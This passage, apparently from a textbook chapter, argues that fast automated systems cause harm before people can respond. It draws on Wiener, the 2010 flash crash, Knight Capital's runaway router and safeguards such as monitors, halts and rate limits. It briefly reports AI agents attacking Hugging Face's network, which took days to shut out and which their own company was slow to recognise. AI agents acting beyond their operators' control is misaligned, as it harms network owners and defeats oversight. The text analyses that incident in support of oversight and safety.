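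In the slow-down test, the plan stays the same but the answers come at human pace. The Nth Country physicists worked at that pace, with library books, and succeeded. For a group trying to make a weapon, slower answers would add weeks or months to a project that is already long because of the laboratory work, and this delay would help only if someone was looking for the group.

Slowing the system down would protect nearly everyone who writes under a false name, because nobody will spend 150 years of labour identifying 100,000 strangers. Most of these writers have relied on that without thinking about it. The exception is a person with a determined enemy, since an investigator could still find her in a few hours.

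## Harm nobody intends, when systems act faster than people can respond

A fast system can also do harm when neither the system nor its user has a harmful aim. Norbert Wiener made an early and still very strong case for this in *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960). Wiener was an MIT mathematician who had founded cybernetics, the study of control and communication in living things and machines. He thought a machine could be dangerous without being more intelligent than its makers, because it might finish its task long before they understood how it was doing it.

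### Wiener's argument

1. People give a machine a purpose, which may differ from what they really want.
2. The machine acts so fast that they don't notice the difference until it has finished.
3. They can't undo what it has done.
4. So they can't rely on correcting the machine along the way, and must get its purpose right before they start it.

The first premise requires a mistake, but no hostility. Wiener's example was the sorcerer's apprentice, who gets a broom to carry water and can't make it stop. The broom does exactly what he asked. Wiener wrote that if the boy had needed to look up the right spell in his master's library, he might have drowned before he found it.

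The second premise is about information. A patient with ataxia, a loss of coordination, may have healthy muscles but be unable to stand because he can't sense his body's position. Similarly, an off-switch doesn't help people who don't know they should use it. Wiener also imagined a bottle factory that runs for maximum output and bankrupts its owner, who learns too late that he should have stopped production six months earlier. That example is weaker because six months is enough time to count the bottles, and the owner's problem is that nobody did.

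Nobody can be completely sure that they have given a complicated machine the right purpose, so the standard set by the conclusion is hard to meet. But the argument also depends on the second and third premises, and the conclusion does not follow if people can find out in time what the machine is doing or can undo what it has done.

### The crash of 6 May 2010

Gensler (2010), in *Testimony of Chairman Gary Gensler*, traced part of a stock market crash to a single order. Gensler headed the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), an American regulator. At about 2:30 on the afternoon of the crash, with investors already worried about European debt, a large investor set out to sell 75,000 "E-mini" contracts to protect itself against a fall in share prices. The value of these contracts follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies, and the sale covered about $4.1 billion of shares.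 The investor gave the whole order to a program that aimed to make up 9% of the market's trading volume, with no minimum price and no minimum time for completing the sale.

A program like this sells faster when trading volume rises, even if volume is rising because people are panicking. Selling 75,000 contracts at 9% of volume takes until about 833,000 contracts have traded in the whole market. That is about 42 minutes if the market trades 20,000 contracts a minute, but only about 14 minutes if panic triples that rate.

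Other traders' programs then spread the fall to shares. These programs look for small price differences between related markets, so when the E-mini became cheap they bought it and sold the matching shares, which pushed share prices down. Mary Schapiro, who chaired the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the stock market regulator, described the result in *Testimony on U.S. Equity Market Structure* (2010). The main share indexes fell by more than 5% in five minutes and regained nearly all of it a few minutes later. But 326 securities fell by more than 60%, and many trades took place at a penny a share or less. Many of the most extreme trades used "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at a penny, which traders post without expecting anyone to accept.

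The E-mini stopped falling when the exchange's computers automatically paused trading in it for five seconds. When trading resumed, its price rose, and the programs that had spread the fall also spread the recovery. The timing suggests that the pause helped, though the market might have turned anyway. Trading in many individual shares was still disrupted, and the exchanges later cancelled more than 20,000 trades.

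Speed probably explains why so much happened within minutes in 2010. At human pace, few people would knowingly have sold a sound company's shares for a penny. But prices could still have crashed, because investors can also panic when trading is slow. Schapiro pointed out that prices fell more steeply and for longer in October 1987, when trading was slower and relied less on technology.

Understanding what had happened took much longer than the crash. The CFTC had records of every E-mini trade by the next morning, but the orders for the most important contract alone came to more than 14 million messages. The CFTC and SEC's *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) came out on 30 September, nearly five months later.

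### Knight Capital's 45 minutes

The second case has a much simpler cause, which the SEC's *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013) describes in detail. Knight was a broker that handled about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares. One of its programs, a router, split customers' orders into smaller ones and sent them to the exchanges.

The router still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had relied on a counter to detect when a customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter to another part of the program without testing whether Power Peg still worked. In late July 2012 Knight began installing new code on the router's eight servers. The new code reused the setting that had once switched on Power Peg, so the old function had to be removed from every server, but a technician missed one and nobody checked.

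On 1 August, seven servers worked properly, but the eighth ran Power Peg, which kept sending orders because the counter was no longer there to stop it. In about 45 minutes, 212 customer orders led to four million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it didn't want, and had sold about $3.15 billion of other shares that it didn't own. It lost more than $460 million getting out of these positions.

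Senior staff saw a large position building up in one account but couldn't quickly tell where it came from. Their monitoring screen had no alarms, didn't show the limits, and fell behind when trading was heavy. In one attempted fix, they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working, and those servers then began to run Power Peg as well. Knight eventually stopped the orders itself.

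A clerk making the same mistake by hand, at one order every ten seconds, would have placed 270 orders in 45 minutes. At Knight's average loss of $115 a trade, they would have cost about $31,000. He would have needed 15 months of nonstop work to place four million. His instructions would have been just as wrong, so nearly all of Knight's loss came from speed. The SEC wrote that without proper controls, the speed of automated trading can "turn an otherwise manageable error into an extreme event".

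But Knight also had time that it didn't use. From 8:01 that morning until the market opened at 9:30, its computers sent staff 97 emails containing the error "Power Peg disabled". Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally didn't read them. A slower router would have given staff more time, but they would still have had to look for the problem.

### The cost of a late response

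Both cases follow a simple formula. If a fault does harm at a steady rate *r*, the total harm *H* before people correct it is

*H* = *r* × (*t*<sub>notice</sub> + *t*<sub>decide</sub> + *t*<sub>stop</sub>)

The three times are how long people take to notice the fault, to decide what to do and to stop it.

Suppose a shop clerk misreads a rule and pays a $50 refund to the wrong customer every five minutes. His manager notices after two hours, takes half an hour to decide that the refunds are wrong, and needs ten minutes to stop them. By then the clerk has made 32 wrong payments, worth $1,600. A program that misread the rule in the same way and paid 20 refunds a second would make 192,000 wrong payments in those 160 minutes, worth $9.6 million. To keep the loss to $1,600, someone would have to notice the refunds, decide they were wrong and stop the program within 1.6 seconds.

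By this formula, harm can also be enormous even when it happens slowly. Cars burned leaded petrol for decades before most governments banned it, and the damage built up because people took so long to recognise it and act.

Assuming that harm accumulates at a steady rate is often too optimistic. If a fault spreads from computer to computer and the number affected doubles every ten minutes, one faulty computer becomes 64 after an hour and 4,096 after two, so the second hour of delay does far more harm than the first. Some harm happens all at once, and even an instant response comes too late.

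### Monitors as fast as the machine

When a machine acts too fast for people to respond, the obvious solution is to have another machine stop it. Knight had set a $2 million limit on the account where the unwanted shares were piling up, but hadn't connected the limit to anything that could stop orders. At that morning's average pace, the account would have reached the limit in about a second, so an automatic stop would have prevented almost all of the loss.

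One part of Knight's system did register that the customers' orders were complete, but it didn't pass this on to the router. The SEC suggested an even simpler check, which would compare the orders going into the router with those coming out. A monitor like this works well because it is much simpler than the system it checks, and it can stop the orders without diagnosing why 212 of them have turned into millions.

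A fast monitor can also make mistakes. If it checks ten million payments a day and wrongly blocks one in 100,000, staff have to release 100 good payments every day. They may start releasing everything by habit, including payments it was right to block.

Fast safeguards can also cause harm in combination. An investor can place a stop-loss order, which sells automatically if the price falls below a set level. This is sensible for one investor, but if thousands do it, each wave of sales can push the price low enough to trigger the next. The five-second pause exists partly to interrupt such chains of sales.

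In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers its software protects. Security companies send updates out quickly because new attacks spread quickly. CrowdStrike withdrew this update after 78 minutes, but by Microsoft's estimate about 8.5 million Windows computers had crashed, and staff had to repair many of them by hand.

### Armies and networks

Wiener expected that people might use learning machines to decide when to launch nuclear weapons. Such a machine would have to learn from war games, because enough real nuclear wars to learn from would probably wipe out humanity first. If the rules for winning the game differed from what the country wanted, the machine might win by those rules and destroy the country in the process.

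Two such machines could also escalate a conflict by reacting to each other. Suppose two hostile countries each have a system that always keeps its alert level one step above the other's and opens fire at level ten. A flock of birds on the radar puts the first system at level one. The second goes to two, the first to three, and so on until one reaches ten and fires. At one second per step, those nine steps take nine seconds. If an officer must approve each step and takes 20 minutes to do so, they take three hours, which is long enough to telephone the other side or check the radar again. Neither system has a hostile aim, and each country could call its own rule purely defensive.

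In September 1983 a Soviet warning system reported incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged it to be a false alarm, partly because a real attack was unlikely to consist of only five missiles. An automatic rule could have used that reason only if a programmer had thought of it beforehand.

As far as anyone knows, no war has started through automated escalation, so this argument rests mostly on an analogy with markets. Governments fear war more than brokers fear trading losses, which is a reason to expect governments to take more care. But the analogy is too reassuring in other ways, because an exchange can pause all trading at once and cancel trades afterwards. No one has the authority to make two armies pause, and a battle can't be undone.

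The Hugging Face attack is more direct evidence about AI agents in computer networks. Hugging Face took about two days to shut out the last agents, and OpenAI apparently took even longer to realise that they were its own. An agent that acts once every ten seconds can take more than 17,000 actions in two days. One incident can't show how quickly companies usually respond, and speed wasn't the only problem, since 700 human hackers could also do a lot of damage in two days. But a company that takes days to notice an attack by its own agents can't count on correcting them in time.

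Defenders can let software cut off any computer that behaves suspiciously, which takes seconds. This works well when the computer belongs to a thief, but cutting off one that controls the drug pumps on a hospital ward may do more harm than the attack.

### Why people give up their veto

As Luuk warned, companies have a commercial reason to drop slow approval steps. That reason becomes stronger when a rival might drop them first. Grey and Segerie call such competition a "risk amplifier" because it pushes companies to deploy systems before testing them properly.

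Suppose two rival trading firms each have a person approve every large order. If only one firm drops the approval, it takes $3 million a year of business from the other. Dropping it also raises the firm's yearly chance of a $200 million accident by one percentage point, an expected cost of $2 million a year. If its rival keeps the approval, a firm gains $1 million a year by dropping it. If its rival has dropped it, a firm loses $3 million a year by keeping the approval and only $2 million by dropping it. Both firms therefore drop it, and each is $2 million a year worse off than if both had kept it, not counting what their accidents cost other people.

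Stock markets made this change within about ten years. Schapiro told the Senate that by 2010 the fastest exchanges could accept and complete an order in less than a thousandth of a second, whereas a decade earlier people had carried out most share trades by hand or by telephone. People handed over these decisions partly because of rivalry and partly because machines did the job more cheaply. Many pension and mutual funds told the SEC that their trading costs had fallen.

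A company that pays for its own accidents has a reason to keep some safeguards. Knight had that reason, and it had also had a warning. In October 2011, it lost nearly $7.5 million because one of its systems kept using test data after the market opened. Knight fixed that system but didn't consider whether others could also send wrong orders.

People can also stop checking actions carefully while a rule still requires their approval. A person who must approve 1,000 actions in an eight-hour day has about 29 seconds for each. If nearly all of the actions are fine, she will probably stop reading them carefully.

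### What brakes cost

Bart Chilton, a CFTC commissioner, wanted markets to have brief halts, which he called "deep breath mechanisms" in *Statement of Commissioner Bart Chilton Regarding Preliminary CFTC-SEC Staff Findings*. Just over six weeks after the crash, exchanges began halting trading in a large company's shares if the price moved 10% within five minutes.

A trading halt gives people time to notice and decide, but it also blocks anyone who urgently needs to sell. Traders who expect a halt may rush to sell before it starts. The right length is also hard to choose. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, members of an advisory committee thought the five-second pause had worked well but might be too short if big news broke. Some systems can't safely stop at all, such as an autopilot in the middle of a landing.

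A rate limit reduces *r* instead. If the shop allows its program only one refund a second, the same mistake costs $480,000 instead of $9.6 million. But after a large product recall, 200,000 legitimate refunds would take more than two days. The shop could raise the limit for the recall, but it would then have less protection when its staff were busiest.

Limits also catch only the errors that someone expected. Knight's router refused orders priced more than 9.5% away from the current market, which would have stopped some mistakes. This check didn't apply to the 212 orders, because Knight had received them before the market opened.

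Approvals take time, as they did in Luuk's simulation. An organisation can reduce the delay by requiring approval only when an action is large or hard to undo. For example, an assistant program might sort a million emails freely but ask before deleting the archive. Someone still has to decide in advance which actions need approval, and many small permitted actions can add up to a large one.

The last kind of remedy makes actions reversible, so that a late correction still works. The exchanges did this in 2010 when they cancelled trades at prices 60% or more away from those at 2:40 that afternoon. They chose the 60% threshold afterwards. Someone who had sold a $100 share for $40 got it back, but someone who had sold it for $41 did not. Buyers whose trades were cancelled lost the shares they had bought at low prices. The SEC has since approved clearer rules for cancelling trades, but undoing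 a trade always harms anyone who relied on it.

Rules don't guarantee that any of these safeguards exist. In November 2010, partly in response to the crash, the SEC required brokers to control the risk of sending wrong orders to the market. Knight's staff reviewed its systems under the new rule and concluded that they complied, but the staff had not considered what would happen if the router malfunctioned.

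### From a bad morning to a catastrophe

Both market cases fell far short of a catastrophe. Knight's router could reach much of the American stock market, but it could only buy and sell shares there. Knight bore most of the loss, and other traders got better or worse prices than they should have. A faulty system with the same speed and wider access, such as to the controls of power stations and water supplies, could hurt people with no connection to the company that ran it.

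Links between systems can spread a failure beyond what the first system can access, as they did when the fall in the E-mini reached the stock market. How far it spreads depends on the average number *m* of other systems that each failing system brings down, which is similar to the reproduction number in Burtsev's model. If *m* is below 1, the failures die out, though at *m* = 0.9 a single failure still leads to about ten in total. If *m* is above 1, they can keep spreading until few systems are left to reach.

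Speed can push *m* over that threshold. Suppose a fault can pass from each system to two others, and operators who notice in time cut three-quarters of the links. Then *m* is 0.5 and the fault soon dies out. If the fault moves on before they can react, *m* is 2. The only difference between the two cases is whether people have time to disconnect anything. Operators can also keep some systems separate from the start, but they then lose the benefits of those links.

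The third condition is that the damage lasts. An hour-long blackout is mostly a nuisance. If the same fault destroys large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace, hospitals and water pumps may run out of generator fuel long before the power returns. Regulators could expand the use of trading halts within weeks of the 2010 crash because the markets had survived. Grey and Segerie point out that humanity couldn't learn from an existential catastrophe in this way.

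A missile launch may meet all three conditions if the other side's systems respond automatically. Slowing the decision to launch would give an officer like Petrov time to question the warning, whereas slowing the missile would help little unless someone could call it back.
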